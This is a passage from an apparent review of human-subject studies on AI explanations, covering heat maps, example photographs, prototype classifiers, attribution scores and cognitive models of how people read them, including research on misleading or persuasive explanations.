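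They then used a program that started from random numbers and adjusted an attribution until the network predicted that people would make a chosen decision. The only link to the AI model was that the contributions had to add up to a total that supported its recommendation, so the attribution could be completely unfaithful to how the model reached that recommendation.

When Li and Yin designed attributions to make people judge men as high earners and women as low earners, people's decisions became less fair, although the AI's predictions were the same as in the other groups. Attributions designed to encourage correct decisions improved people's performance in most tasks. People generally noticed nothing odd about either kind of explanation. Li and Yin also cite earlier research in which matching explanations to people's own reasons made people agree with the AI more often.

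Buçinca and colleagues' method guards against this by using the task model's weights to determine which differences the explanation mentions. The human model selects only the alternative. But GPT-4 then adds facts, and one of the researchers had to check its text by hand. People's unaided decisions improved, which is evidence that the explanations informed them. But they followed wrong suggestions as often as they did with ordinary explanations, so the explanations didn't help them recognise the AI's mistakes. Buçinca and colleagues warn that explanations designed for learning could teach people falsehoods if the AI's reasons were wrong.

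Fluent explanations can persuade without any tailoring. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people predicted incomes or school results with help from GPT-4o. Some saw only its prediction, while others also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations made people follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong, and did not significantly change their accuracy. *The explanation makes sense* (2026) similarly reports that explanations made people judging news articles for bias more confident, even when the AI's label differed from the reference label.

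Conversation seems to be more persuasive than a fixed message. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), assistants won people over in 42% of conversations, while a static hint did so in 17% of cases. In the final round, where the assistant always argued for a wrong answer, people agreed with it 29% of the time, although their average confidence in their original answers had been 95%. The difference between conversations and hints may be partly because an assistant in conversation can respond to a person's particular reasons, but it also has more chances to argue.

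Tailored arguments can also correct false beliefs. *Just the Facts* (2026) analyses dialogues in which an AI tried to reduce people's belief in conspiracy theories. Participants were asked what had persuaded them, and the researchers coded the answers of 584 whose belief had fallen. These people mostly mentioned facts, evidence and logic that addressed their own case, and far fewer mentioned the AI's expertise or trustworthiness. Their accounts of why they changed their minds may be unreliable, since Li and Yin's participants generally saw nothing wrong with the explanations that had misled them.

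## Checking an image label with heat maps or example photographs

An informative explanation should help people tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones. This is simple to test with image labels. A classifier labels a photograph "lorikeet", a person accepts or rejects the label, and the experimenter counts how often the person is right.

To help the person decide whether the label is right, a program could show a heat map of the photograph or some photographs of lorikeets from the classifier's training data. Unlike a heat map, the training photographs give the person something to compare the picture with, much as comparable houses help someone judge a price.

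### Three similar photographs against a heat map

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) tested both kinds of help on 320 members of the public in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*. Half judged labels for ImageNet photographs, which mostly show familiar things, and half judged labels for photographs of 120 breeds of dog. Everyone saw the photograph, its label and the classifier's confidence in that label. One group saw nothing else. Three groups also saw a heat map, and the last group also saw the three training photographs with that label that were most similar to the one being judged.

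Two of the heat maps, Grad-CAM and Extremal Perturbation, explain the classifier. The third highlights the most prominent object in the picture without using the classifier. The table shows how often each group was right.

| Help besides the confidence score | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Map of the most prominent object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
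| Three similar photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

People shown similar photographs did significantly better at checking ImageNet labels than people shown Grad-CAM heat maps. When checking dog breeds, they did significantly worse than people shown only the confidence score.

The mix of photographs was unusual, though. The classifier labelled a third of them correctly and another third incorrectly. The researchers had altered the remaining third very slightly to make the classifier mislabel them (adversarial images). Someone who rejected every label would therefore have been right about 67% of the time, more often than any of the dog groups.

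The researchers also estimated how people would do on unaltered photographs in their natural proportions. On ImageNet, a fixed rule that accepted any label above a certain confidence was right 80.8% of the time. People shown confidence scores were right 84.8% of the time, and those also shown heat maps were right up to 88.8% of the time. Similar photographs helped about as much as the best heat maps. On dog breeds, people shown similar photographs were right 82.9% of the time, against the fixed rule's 81.1%, while every other group did worse than the rule. So the harm from similar photographs on dog breeds came from the altered pictures.

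Similar photographs help people spot a wrong label when they reveal a difference. In one case, the classifier labelled a bee-eater "lorikeet", but the lorikeets in the training photographs had a blue and orange pattern that the bird in the picture didn't have. This is an alignable difference, which people find easily. The heat map highlighted the bird, but heat maps often highlight the main object whether the label is right or wrong. With dogs, the most similar photographs often showed a breed almost identical to the true one, so people saw a good match and accepted the wrong label.

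People did about as well with the control map, which marks the most prominent object, as with Grad-CAM. This suggests that they gained little from knowing what this classifier had used. Everyone, including the group with no extra help, read a short definition of the label and saw three random photographs of it before every question. The benefit of example photographs on ImageNet therefore came from choosing ones similar to the picture, or from keeping them on screen during the decision.

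Nguyen and colleagues repeated the ImageNet test with 11 machine-learning researchers. The six who saw similar photographs were right 76.7% of the time, compared with 68.0% for the five who saw Grad-CAM heat maps. The groups are tiny, but these results don't suggest that expertise makes heat maps the better choice.

### Automatic scores and ratings

Developers usually choose between heat-map methods by computing a score, which is much cheaper than recruiting people to test them. Three common scores measure whether the highlighted area matches a box drawn by hand around the object. In the 2021 experiment, Nguyen and colleagues compared these scores with how often people judged each photograph correctly. The strongest correlation was 0.22, which accounts for less than 5% of the variation in people's accuracy. For Extremal Perturbation, and for Grad-CAM on dogs, the correlations ranged from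 −0.12 to 0.07.

This is less surprising given that the scores measure how well a map covers the object. A map that covers a dog perfectly gets the top score, but the person already knows where the dog is and needs to know its breed. The comparison also included only photographs that the classifier had labelled correctly, so it did not test whether high-scoring maps help people catch mistakes.

In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of scores. Their 166 participants, mostly graduates in computing, saw maps from Grad-CAM, LIME or Guided Backpropagation, which mainly highlights edges. For each of 12 labels, they estimated how often the classifier was right and predicted which of six more photographs it would label correctly.

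Grad-CAM helped people most. Their estimates of the classifier's accuracy were off by an average of 18 percentage points, compared with 20 for Guided Backpropagation and 21 for LIME. But Guided Backpropagation had the best results on four of the seven automatic scores. Some scores were worse for maps that led to better estimates. For example, one penalises maps that change a lot when the photograph changes slightly, yet with Grad-CAM and LIME, people made better estimates from the maps that changed more. For two of the three methods, people made better estimates when the maps overlapped more with the object, unlike in the 2021 experiment. With only 12 labels, a few unusual ones could have produced any of these patterns.

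People's satisfaction ratings were no better a guide to which map was most useful. They were about 4 out of 5 for all three methods, although even the Grad-CAM group got 37% of its predictions about individual photographs wrong. Kares and colleagues did not include a group without heat maps, so the study can't show whether any of the three methods was better than having no map.

Researchers still use ratings to evaluate new methods. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) asked 65 graduate students whether each of 60 heat maps gave them enough information to understand the classifier's decision and whether it made them trust the label. Their answers may not show which maps people can use.

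### Classifiers that decide by matching patches

In the 2021 experiment, the similar photographs were a post hoc explanation. The classifier had not compared the picture with them, and another program found them afterwards. Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022), in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, built two classifiers that actually use such photographs to choose a label. They work in three steps:

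1. The classifier finds the 50 training photographs most similar to the picture as a whole.
2. It divides the picture and each of the 50 photographs into a grid of 49 patches, finds five important pairs of matching patches, and uses them to rank the 50 again.
3. It returns the most common label among the top 20.

In one of the two classifiers, called CHM-Corr, the ranking score for a picture Q and a training photograph G is a simple sum:

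S(Q, G) = cos(q₁, g₁) + cos(q₂, g₂) + … + cos(q₅, g₅)

Here qᵢ and gᵢ are the lists of numbers that represent the two patches in pair i, and cos is their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction. The explanation shows up to five of the top-ranked photographs that have the chosen label, and boxes mark the matching patches.

Comparing patches can correct mistakes caused by the background. In one example, a classifier that compared whole pictures labelled an ibex "parachute" because the animal stood against a cloudy blue sky. CHM-Corr matched parts of the animal instead and labelled it correctly.

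The two patch-matching classifiers were slightly less accurate than a standard network on ImageNet and on photographs of 200 bird species. On ImageNet, they were right 74.9% and 74.4% of the time, compared with 76.1% for the standard network. On the birds, they were right 85.0% and 83.3% of the time, compared with 85.8%. They did better than the standard network on ImageNet photographs containing a patch designed to make classifiers answer "toaster", getting about 59.5% right compared with 55.0%. But a classifier that compared whole pictures got 59.3% of these right, so nearly all of the gain came from using training photographs rather than from matching patches.

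About 60 people tested each kind of explanation on each dataset. On birds, CHM-Corr users were right 69.7% of the time, compared with 65.5% for people who used the standard network and saw no explanation. CHM-Corr users rejected more wrong labels (53.5% against 41.2%) but accepted fewer right ones (86.0% against 89.9%). When the researchers hid the boxes but kept the same photographs, accuracy fell to 65.7%. This is the clearest evidence that the matched patches themselves helped, because nothing else about the explanation changed.

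On ImageNet, the boxes made no significant difference, and people who used the standard network without an explanation did best, at 81.6%. Nguyen and colleagues point out that each classifier's users saw different photographs and different mistakes, so the standard network's mistakes may have been easier to spot. Still, most people can recognise an ImageNet object without help, but few can tell similar birds apart.

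### Photographs from rival labels

Photographs that all have the predicted label can only show how well the picture fits that label. If the classifier predicts "Caspian tern", a person who sees five Caspian terns may accept the label because they don't know that another tern looks almost the same. Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *PCNN*, still used five photographs but took one from each of the classifier's five most probable labels, which provides the contrast cases missing from the earlier explanations.

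In a test where 60 people checked labels on bird images, accuracy rose from 54.6% with photographs of the predicted species alone to 64.6% with photographs of rival species as well. As with patch matching, people rejected many more of the wrong labels but also more of the right ones.

| Explanation | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None (2022) | 89.9% | 41.2% |
| Matched patches from CHM-Corr (2022) | 86.0% | 53.5% |
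| Five photographs of the predicted species (2023) | 91.0% | 22.3% |
| One photograph of each of five species (2023) | 79.8% | 49.3% |

Whether this is an improvement depends on how often the classifier is wrong. Both studies used equal numbers of right and wrong labels. Let p be the share of wrong labels. Compared with photographs of the predicted species alone, rival photographs raise overall accuracy by 27.0 × p percentage points because people reject more wrong labels, and lower it by 11.2 × (1 − p) points because people also reject more right ones. The gain is larger than the loss only if p is above 29%. For the patches, the threshold is 24%.

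The 2023 classifier was wrong about only 11.4% of bird photographs. If people accepted and rejected labels at the same rates as in the experiment, they would be right about 76% of the time with rival photographs and 83% with photographs of the predicted species. They would be right about 89% of the time if they accepted every label. Rival photographs would still be worthwhile if accepting a wrong label were more than about three times as harmful as rejecting a right one, which could easily be true of a medical scan.

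Another solution is to let the classifier decide when it is confident and have people decide the rest. In the 2022 study, Nguyen and colleagues estimated the accuracy of such teams. On ImageNet, the teams beat the classifiers alone by an average of 2.1 percentage points, but on birds the average gain was only 0.02 points. The best team on each dataset used the standard network without an explanation.

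Rival photographs helped the classifier more clearly than they helped people. Nguyen and colleagues trained a second network to judge whether two photographs show the same species, then used its scores to adjust the classifier's probabilities. Accuracy on birds rose from 85.8% to 88.6%, and weaker networks gained 11 or 12 points.

### Do people see the same similarities?

An explanation that matches parts of pictures relies on people seeing why the parts match. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested whether they do, in 19 studies with 950 participants. Two of the classifiers they tested use prototypes, which are small patches of training photographs that the model has learned to treat as typical. ProtoPNet adds up a picture's similarity to the prototypes of each label. ProtoTree makes a series of yes/no decisions about whether a particular prototype is present.

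People rated how similar each prototype was to the part of the picture the model matched it to. For ProtoTree, the correlation between their ratings and the model's scores was 0.06, or almost none. For ProtoPNet, the two rank correlations were −0.25 and −0.52, and neither differed significantly from zero. So when these models count two patches as a good match, people may well see no particular resemblance.

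The correlation would be easier to interpret with a measure of how well people agreed with one another. In the study by Li and colleagues, participants hardly agreed. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) makes the related criticism that fine-grained ratings of vague concepts are unreliable. It also criticizes HIVE for hiding the models' similarity values and grouping the prototypes by label, so that people did not follow the process the models use.

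ProtoTree is designed to be interpretable, but it can take up to 10 decisions to reach a label, and people in pilot tests found this overwhelming. Kim and colleagues therefore simplified the explanations by asking participants to make only the last two decisions.

HIVE also tested whether explanations help people judge labels. When people saw one bird label and its explanation, they believed 66% to 76% of the right labels, depending on the method, but also 54% to 67% of the wrong ones. In a harder task, people saw four possible labels with an explanation for each and had to pick the right one, which they would do 25% of the time by guessing. The experimenters hid the names of the labels, so people had to rely on the explanations.

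| Method | Kind of explanation | Correct when the model was right | Correct when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Post hoc heat map | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| ProtoPNet | Prototypes, by design | 54.5% | – |
| BagNet | Heat map, by design | 45.6% | 32.0% |
| ProtoTree | Prototypes, by design | 33.8% | – |

Grad-CAM did best when the model was right, but was almost useless when the model was wrong. People could compare the heat maps for four labels, so the test was contrastive in a sense. The maps may have helped little with mistakes because each one showed the evidence for one label separately. The comparison between methods is rough because they explained different models and the tasks differed slightly.

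BagNet makes a heat map for each label, adds up the values in each map, and chooses the label with the highest total. To find the label it had chosen, people only had to pick the reddest map, but knowing this rule was not enough when the maps looked alike. They found the chosen label 50.4% of the time when it was right and 30.0% of the time when it was wrong.

Even so, people wanted explanations. On average, they said they would choose a model without explanations only if it were at least 6.2 percentage points more accurate in a low-risk setting, and 10.9 points more accurate in a high-risk one. Giving up that much accuracy to get explanations could be a mistake, since the explanations often led people to believe wrong labels.

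### Heat maps that contain the answer

*Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (Im, Andreas and Zhou, 2023) tested whether heat maps fail because current methods produce poor ones. The study used an "oracle" heat map designed to reveal the right answer. The participants had some experience of machine learning and did two tasks with models that detect buses and trains. In the first, they chose which of two models was more likely to be right about a picture. In the second, they predicted whether a model would change its answer after part of the picture was blurred.

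The oracle maps followed simple rules. In the first task, for example, the map highlighted a vehicle if the model had detected a bus or train, and some other object if it had not. The difference between the two models' maps always indicated the right choice. Participants could learn what the highlighting meant from 32 practice examples.

People who saw the oracle maps throughout were right 75.6% of the time in the first task, compared with 67.8% for people with no explanation. In the second task, the figures were 68.1% and 56.9%. Neither difference was statistically significant, and Im and colleagues conclude that there is no evidence even these maps help. But the study had only 43 participants, split into seven groups of about six. A real gain of 8 or 11 percentage points could easily go undetected in groups that small, so the result doesn't show that ideal heat maps are useless.

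Participants' written comments suggest one way heat maps can do harm. In the second task, the simplest useful pattern was that blurring never changed an answer of "no bus or train". Of the people given no explanation, 83% mentioned this, compared with 33% of those given oracle maps and 13% of those given ordinary heat maps. One person who saw Grad-CAM maps concluded instead that the model struggled with vehicles at certain angles. The maps seem to have drawn people's attention to individual pictures and away from the model's overall behaviour, though again the numbers are very small.

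### Where heat maps help

The 68 user studies in *How explainable AI affects human performance* report benefits, harms and many null results. Heat maps helped people decide what a picture showed less often than they helped them work out something about the model, such as what it would answer or whether it had a bias. The benefits mostly came when the model was right in tasks about the picture, and when it was wrong in tasks about the model. The choice of heat-map method mattered surprisingly little.

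This pattern makes sense because a heat map shows which parts of an image a model relied on, but not how it used them. A highlighted patch of snow immediately reveals that a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them, but a highlighted face looks reasonable even when the classifier has mistaken one breed for another. Checking a label falls between the two kinds of task, since people can judge the picture, the model or both.

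Heat maps also add little if people already look in the right place. Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Do Saliency-Based Explainable AI Methods Help Us Understand AI's Decisions?*, trained 68 people to predict the behaviour of a program that finds vehicles in street scenes. During training, some saw only the program's results, while others also saw heat maps. Both groups got better at predicting where the program would detect a vehicle that wasn't there, and whether covering part of a vehicle would change the program's answer. The heat maps made no difference. Eye tracking suggested that people were already looking at the features that mattered to the program. But the paper cites two earlier studies in which heat maps did help people predict an image classifier's labels.

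How well people can recognise a picture from a heat map also depends on the type of picture. In Müller, Thoß and colleagues' *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, people had to name a picture from only the parts that a heat map marked as most important. With Grad-CAM, they could easily recognise landscapes and indoor scenes but not single objects. The opposite was true of XRAI, a method that highlights whole segments of a picture.

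Researchers can also judge heat maps by comparing them with human explanations. In *Explanation strategies in humans versus current explainable artificial intelligence*, Qi, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tracked the eyes of 62 people as they named pictures and then explained their answers in writing. People looked around more when explaining than when naming. Those who explored widely tended to describe what they could see, and experts rated their explanations as better for teaching a new category (4.4 against 3.7 out of 7). Those who focused on the object relied more on concepts, such as what kind of thing it was. Readers who couldn't see the picture correctly guessed the label from 63% of these concept-based explanations, compared with 53% of the more visual ones.

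The classifier's heat maps most resembled the gaze of people who explored widely while explaining. They may therefore suit someone learning a new category, but they leave out the conceptual half of what people say. The resemblance may not mean much, because a plain outline of the object matched people's gaze better than Grad-CAM did, and about as well as a second method, RISE. Only a corrected version of RISE matched gaze better than the outline did.

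Recent experiments have not changed the overall picture. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), experts saw the named concepts a model had detected and could correct them. They were right 75% of the time, or 81.7% if they also saw heat maps. The difference is promising, but the p-value was 0.09 even on a one-sided test. In a separate study with members of the public, the biggest improvement came from using a more accurate model. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) gave people visual puzzles and showed them an answer from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then its explanation. Seeing the answer improved their accuracy, but seeing the explanation only made them more confident.

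### Interpretable by design or explained afterwards

Some researchers think the solution is to replace black boxes with models whose reasoning people can follow directly. Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions need such models. Their main advantage is that the explanation shows how the model reached its decision. CHM-Corr, for example, displays the patches it used to rank the photographs, whereas a post hoc explanation can be convincing and still misrepresent the model.

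Newer prototype models classify bird photographs about as accurately as standard networks, which largely answers the usual objection that prototype models are less accurate. Nguyen and colleagues list results for several prototype models based on similar networks. ProtoPNet was right 81.1% of the time and ProtoTree 82.2%, compared with 85.8% for the standard network. Later prototype models reached 86.6% and 87.0%.

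A stronger objection is that these models are only partly interpretable. CHM-Corr chooses its 50 candidates by comparing whole pictures, and the explanation doesn't show that step. A neural network also produces the numbers that represent each patch, so people can see that two patches matched but not why. The HIVE results suggest they often can't guess why, either. So even a faithful explanation may not help a person spot a wrong label.

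*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) compares models with human experts, who often can't accurately explain how they reached a decision. In studies Oh cites, experts' explanations did not match where they had been looking. We trust experts anyway because their judgments have proved reliable. Oh argues that we should likewise accept approximate explanations of a model, provided we state their limits and test what they suggest. For example, if an attribution suggests that a diagnostic model relies on a certain biological marker, scientists can test experimentally whether the marker is involved in the disease.

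The comparison with experts supports less than Oh wants. A doctor's good record is a reason to trust the diagnosis, but not the doctor's account of how they reached it. Similarly, a classifier's accuracy is a reason to accept its labels, but it is not evidence that its heat maps are correct. The argument from testing is better because it allows an explanation to be wrong in places, as the experiment will expose the errors. Oh limits the defence to scientific research and excludes methods that do no better than random attribution.

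These two positions suit different people, so they conflict less than they seem to. An auditor who wants to know what a model relies on has good reason to prefer one that is interpretable by design, and a scientist looking for hypotheses can use a post hoc method and test the results. Someone deciding whether a photograph shows a lorikeet or a bee-eater usually can't run an experiment. They need evidence about the bird, and a photograph of a bee-eater provides it even if the classifier never used one.

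## What people do with attribution scores

A table of attribution scores takes more work to interpret than a heat map, which lies on top of the image it explains. Readers have to combine entries such as "age +0.2, education −0.1" with the feature values to predict what the model will do. Researchers usually test how well people make this prediction, a task called forward simulation, and the results depend heavily on whether people can still see the scores while they answer.

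### Early tests of LIME and SHAP

Hase and Bansal (2020) ran one of the first careful tests on tables and text in *Evaluating Explainable AI*. Their participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. They studied 16 cases with the model's predictions and then predicted its output for new cases. They then saw the same 16 cases with explanations and repeated their predictions. The new cases had no explanations because LIME displays the model's predicted probability, which would have given away the answer. In a second test, students saw a case with its explanation and predicted what the model would do after someone edited the case.

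Across both tests, LIME raised accuracy on census records by 11 percentage points, from a baseline of about 71% (p = 0.014), but on film reviews by only 1 point, from about 63%. None of the other four methods clearly helped with either kind of data. The census result was one of ten such comparisons, and it misses the p-value threshold of 0.005 that a strict correction would require. Practice may also have helped, since the round with explanations always came second, but it can't account for the whole gain because students using the other methods had the same practice and improved by at most 5 points. The students' ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones would help them.

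*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) repeated the forward simulation on tables with a program in place of the students. After training on 16 examples, the program was right 94% of the time with LIME and 82% without explanations. The students were right 82% of the time with LIME and 71% without. But the program was given the explanation of the case it was predicting, which Hase and Bansal had deliberately withheld from the students, so its higher score with LIME doesn't show that people miss much of the information in LIME's explanations.

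People with technical training also misread these explanations. In *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods*, Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues (2023) gave LIME or SHAP charts to 46 people with experience in machine learning or data science. The charts explained how a model had sorted Boston homes into three price classes. The researchers renamed the features F1 to F5 because people in a trial run had relied on what they already believed about features such as the crime rate.

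The two groups understood the charts about equally well overall, but the SHAP users' average score fell from 8.2 to 5.6 when the home was close to the border between two classes. The SHAP charts also changed scale from one home to the next, so several people thought a long bar meant a large contribution when it meant a tiny one.

### Three displays, several strategies

These studies counted correct answers but didn't show how people reached them. In *CoAX*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 20 undergraduates to think aloud as they predicted a model's decisions, such as whether it would label a wine high or low quality. Each case had five attributes. Some students saw only the attributes' values. Others also saw either importance scores, which show how much an attribute mattered but not in which direction, or signed attributions, which show both.

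Students who saw no scores picked out a few attributes that seemed to matter in general and looked for similar cases in their memory. Students who saw signed attributions all did the same thing, which was to add up the bars on each side, often counting only the longest ones. Importance scores led to three different strategies:

- Some students looked at the attributes with the highest scores and recalled earlier cases with similar values on them.
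- Some worked out from earlier cases which way each attribute pushed, then added up the scores as if they had signs.
- Some looked for patterns in the scores alone, such as "if Vinegar Taint is more important than Alcohol", and ignored the values. This is a mistake, because an attribute can be equally important when it is very high and when it is very low.

A few students found the scores confusing and went back to ignoring them.

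Rawshan and colleagues then tested 335 people online, after excluding 165 who failed a check on whether they could read the display. Each person saw one kind of display, practised on ten cases with feedback, and then predicted further cases both with and without the scores. The table shows how often their predictions were right for models trained on three datasets.

| Display | Income | Forest type | Wine quality |
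|---|---|---|---|
| Never saw scores | 68.4% | 58.0% | 61.3% |
| Importance scores, visible | 80.1% | 61.7% | 65.4% |
| Importance scores, removed | 73.7% | 58.6% | 69.1% |
| Signed attributions, visible | 85.8% | 94.7% | 83.8% |
| Signed attributions, removed | 79.7% | 56.6% | 66.7% |

The signed attribution bars for a case largely contain the model's answer, so people can nearly read it off by adding them up. This makes the attributions look very effective while they are on the screen. The problem is especially strong for the forest model, which the researchers explained with SHAP, because SHAP contributions add up to the gap between the model's output and its average output. When the researchers removed the bars, people's accuracy on that model fell from 94.7% to 56.6%, slightly below that of people who had never seen any scores.

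Rawshan and colleagues say that people who had practised with scores generally did significantly better once the scores were taken away than people who had never had them. Their statistical tests support this in only one of six comparisons, importance scores for wine. The income results point the same way, but the differences were not significant. So people can use signed attributions to work out one decision without learning much about how the model will treat the next case.

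The strategies also matter for comparative questions. When the scores had no signs, people often compared the current case with particular cases they remembered. They stopped doing this when signs were shown and did arithmetic on the single case instead. To find out why one applicant scored higher than another, they would probably add up both sets of bars and subtract, a method that gave the wrong direction for years of employment in the loan example.

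### A model of the reader

Rawshan and colleagues turned these strategies into a cognitive model, also called CoAX, that imitates a person's answers. For the strategies that rely on memory, it measures how strongly the current case x brings back an earlier case x′:

S(x, x′) = exp(−α d(x, x′) + A)

Here d is the distance between the two cases on the attributes the person is attending to, and α controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. A measures how fresh the memory is and equals −½ ln(t), where t is the time since the person saw the earlier case. A case from four times as long ago therefore counts half as much, and a case counts as forgotten once A drops below a threshold. The chance of answering "type 1" is the share of the total similarity that comes from type 1 cases. If remembered type 1 wines have a total similarity of 0.6 and type 2 wines have 0.2, the chance of answering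 "type 1" is 75%.

For people who add up scores, the formula is:

P(type 1) = σ(ζ Σ aᵣyᵣ)

The size of attribute r's score is aᵣ, and yᵣ is +1 if the attribute favours type 1 and −1 if it favours type 2. The function σ turns the total into a probability, and ζ sets how decisively the person responds to the total. Suppose one attribute favours type 1 by 0.5, another favours type 2 by 0.2, and ζ is 3. The signed scores add up to 0.3, and multiplying by ζ gives 0.9, so the model predicts that the person will answer "type 1" about 71% of the time. The person can see each yᵣ when the attributions are signed, but has to guess it from memory when given importance scores.

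The researchers fitted every strategy to each session and kept the one that best explained the answers. When importance scores were on the screen, the adding strategy fitted best in 37% to 39% of sessions, and the strategy people use without scores fitted best in 22% to 35%. Random guessing was the best fit for about 14% of participants. The researchers inferred these strategies from people's answers because they couldn't ask for a reason on every trial.

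Simulated participants matched the real ones closely, with a correlation of 0.988 between their average accuracies and 0.952 when the income results were broken down by strategy. But the simulated participants' settings came from the same sessions they were supposed to match. The correlations therefore show that the model can reproduce this experiment, but provide little evidence of how well it would predict a new one.

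Predicting individual answers is a harder test. When people saw signed attributions, CoAX gave their actual answers a typical probability of about 73%, compared with 65% for the best of three ordinary machine-learning models. CoAX was also ahead for the other two displays, no scores and importance scores. However, it has more adjustable settings, which make a close fit easier. On BIC, a measure that penalises extra settings and where lower is better, CoAX was slightly ahead for those two displays but behind for signed attributions, at 25.7 against 21.3 and 22.3 for two of the simpler models. The think-aloud study is better evidence than the fitted model that people add up signed bars.

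### Whether more accurate explanations help

Developers of attribution methods work hard to make explanations faithful, assuming that people learn more easily from faithful ones. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tested this by controlling exactly how accurate an explanation was. They invented a classifier, so they knew its rule, which was to label a curve A or B depending on whether one short stretch contained a peak or a valley. Random bumps of about the same size ran along the whole curve, making the important stretch hard to find without help.

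Colours on the chart marked the stretch that supposedly mattered. One group of participants saw the highlighting in the right place. Three other groups saw it shifted so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped with the true stretch. The highlighting showed where to look but not whether to expect a peak or a valley, so participants couldn't get the answer from it alone the way people could with signed attributions.

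Each of the 200 participants predicted 20 labels with feedback and then 20 without. Guessing would give 50%.

| Overlap with the true stretch | Correct predictions | People who could describe the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

People's accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% than at 100%. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, because the data were consistent with anything from a loss of 15 percentage points to a gain of 2. Accuracy did not differ meaningfully between 70% and 55%, which Baer and colleagues interpret as a threshold below which further errors stop mattering. A simpler interpretation is that people at 70% were already so close to guessing that their accuracy could not fall much further. Testing an easier task, in which people could still do fairly well at 70%, would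 help show which interpretation is right.

The results at 100% are more worrying for attribution methods. Even with perfect highlighting and a very simple rule, only 23 of 51 people got at least 80% of the labels right, and many of the rest did little better than chance. Of those 23, only 12 could describe the rule. Nine described a wrong one, such as an overall trend in the curve. They may have learned what to look for without being able to describe it, which is plausible with abstract curves. Across the four groups, 23 people in total described only the highlighting, not the curve beneath it.

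People also judged their own understanding poorly. At 70% overlap, 40% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although their group did barely better than chance. At 100% overlap, 59% agreed. Every group saw some highlighting, so the experiment can't show whether inaccurate highlighting is worse than none.

### Attributions put into words

If bars and colours are hard to use, a program could write the attribution out as a sentence. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared such sentences with the reasons language models give for their own answers. Three small models answered questions about a passage. An attribution method altered parts of the passage to find which ones had most affected the answer, and a template turned the result into text such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". The models also wrote two kinds of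 rationale, a short justification after the answer and step-by-step reasoning before it.

The simulation used another language model, GPT-5-mini, instead of people. GPT-5-mini predicted how each small model would answer a different question about the same passage, first without the explanation and then with it. The table shows how many percentage points each explanation added to the share of exactly correct predictions.

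| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important word | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| Attribution rewritten by a language model | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Justification written after the answer | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Most important sentence and words | +8.9 | +8.1 | +8.8 |
| Most important sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |

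Attribution helped a lot when it was given for whole sentences but was nearly useless for single words. Rewriting it in more fluent language removed most of the benefit, which is a reason not to judge explanations by how well they read.

Step-by-step reasoning did best, but much of its advantage may depend little on which model wrote it. When GPT-5-mini used Llama's reasoning to predict the other two models' answers, its accuracy rose by an average of 18.2 points. The reasoning evidently contains information about the passage that helps predict any model's answers. It can also contain the answer itself. In one of Hong and Roth's examples, the new question is when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the reasoning includes the fact that the passage doesn't mention that office. GPT-5-mini correctly predicted that the model would decline to answer.

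Hong and Roth leave open how closely these results would match results from people. Their predictor can use every word of a long rationale, whereas readers in the CoAX study often looked only at the longest bars. The longer explanations might well have a smaller advantage with human readers.

### Comparing an explanation with one's own

People often have their own idea of what the explanation should be. *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (Yang, Folke and Shafto, 2022) proposes that people start by expecting an AI to decide as they would. When they see an explanation, they compare it with the one they would have given for each possible answer, and shift their guess about the AI's answer towards the one whose explanation matches best.

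The theory is precise enough to calculate. For an image x, a heat map e and a possible label c, a person's belief that the AI chose c is:

P(c | e, x) ∝ P(c | x) · exp(−λ [1 − sim(e, e_c)])

P(c | x) is the person's belief before seeing the map, and e_c is the map they would have drawn for that label. The setting λ controls how much a mismatch counts. The similarity of the two maps is the cosine of their pixel values:

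sim(e, e_c) = Σ eᵢe_cᵢ / (√Σ eᵢ² · √Σ e_cᵢ²)

It runs from 0, for maps with no highlighted pixel in common, to 1.

In a made-up example, a photograph shows a toaster and a quill, and someone is 70% sure that the AI labelled it "toaster". The heat map has a similarity of 0.2 to the map they would draw for a toaster and 0.8 to the one for a quill. With λ set to 3, seeing the map multiplies the person's odds for "quill" by exp(3 × 0.6), or about 6, so they are now 72% sure that the AI said "quill". The calculation needs at least two labels, so in this theory people read even an ordinary heat map by comparing possible labels.

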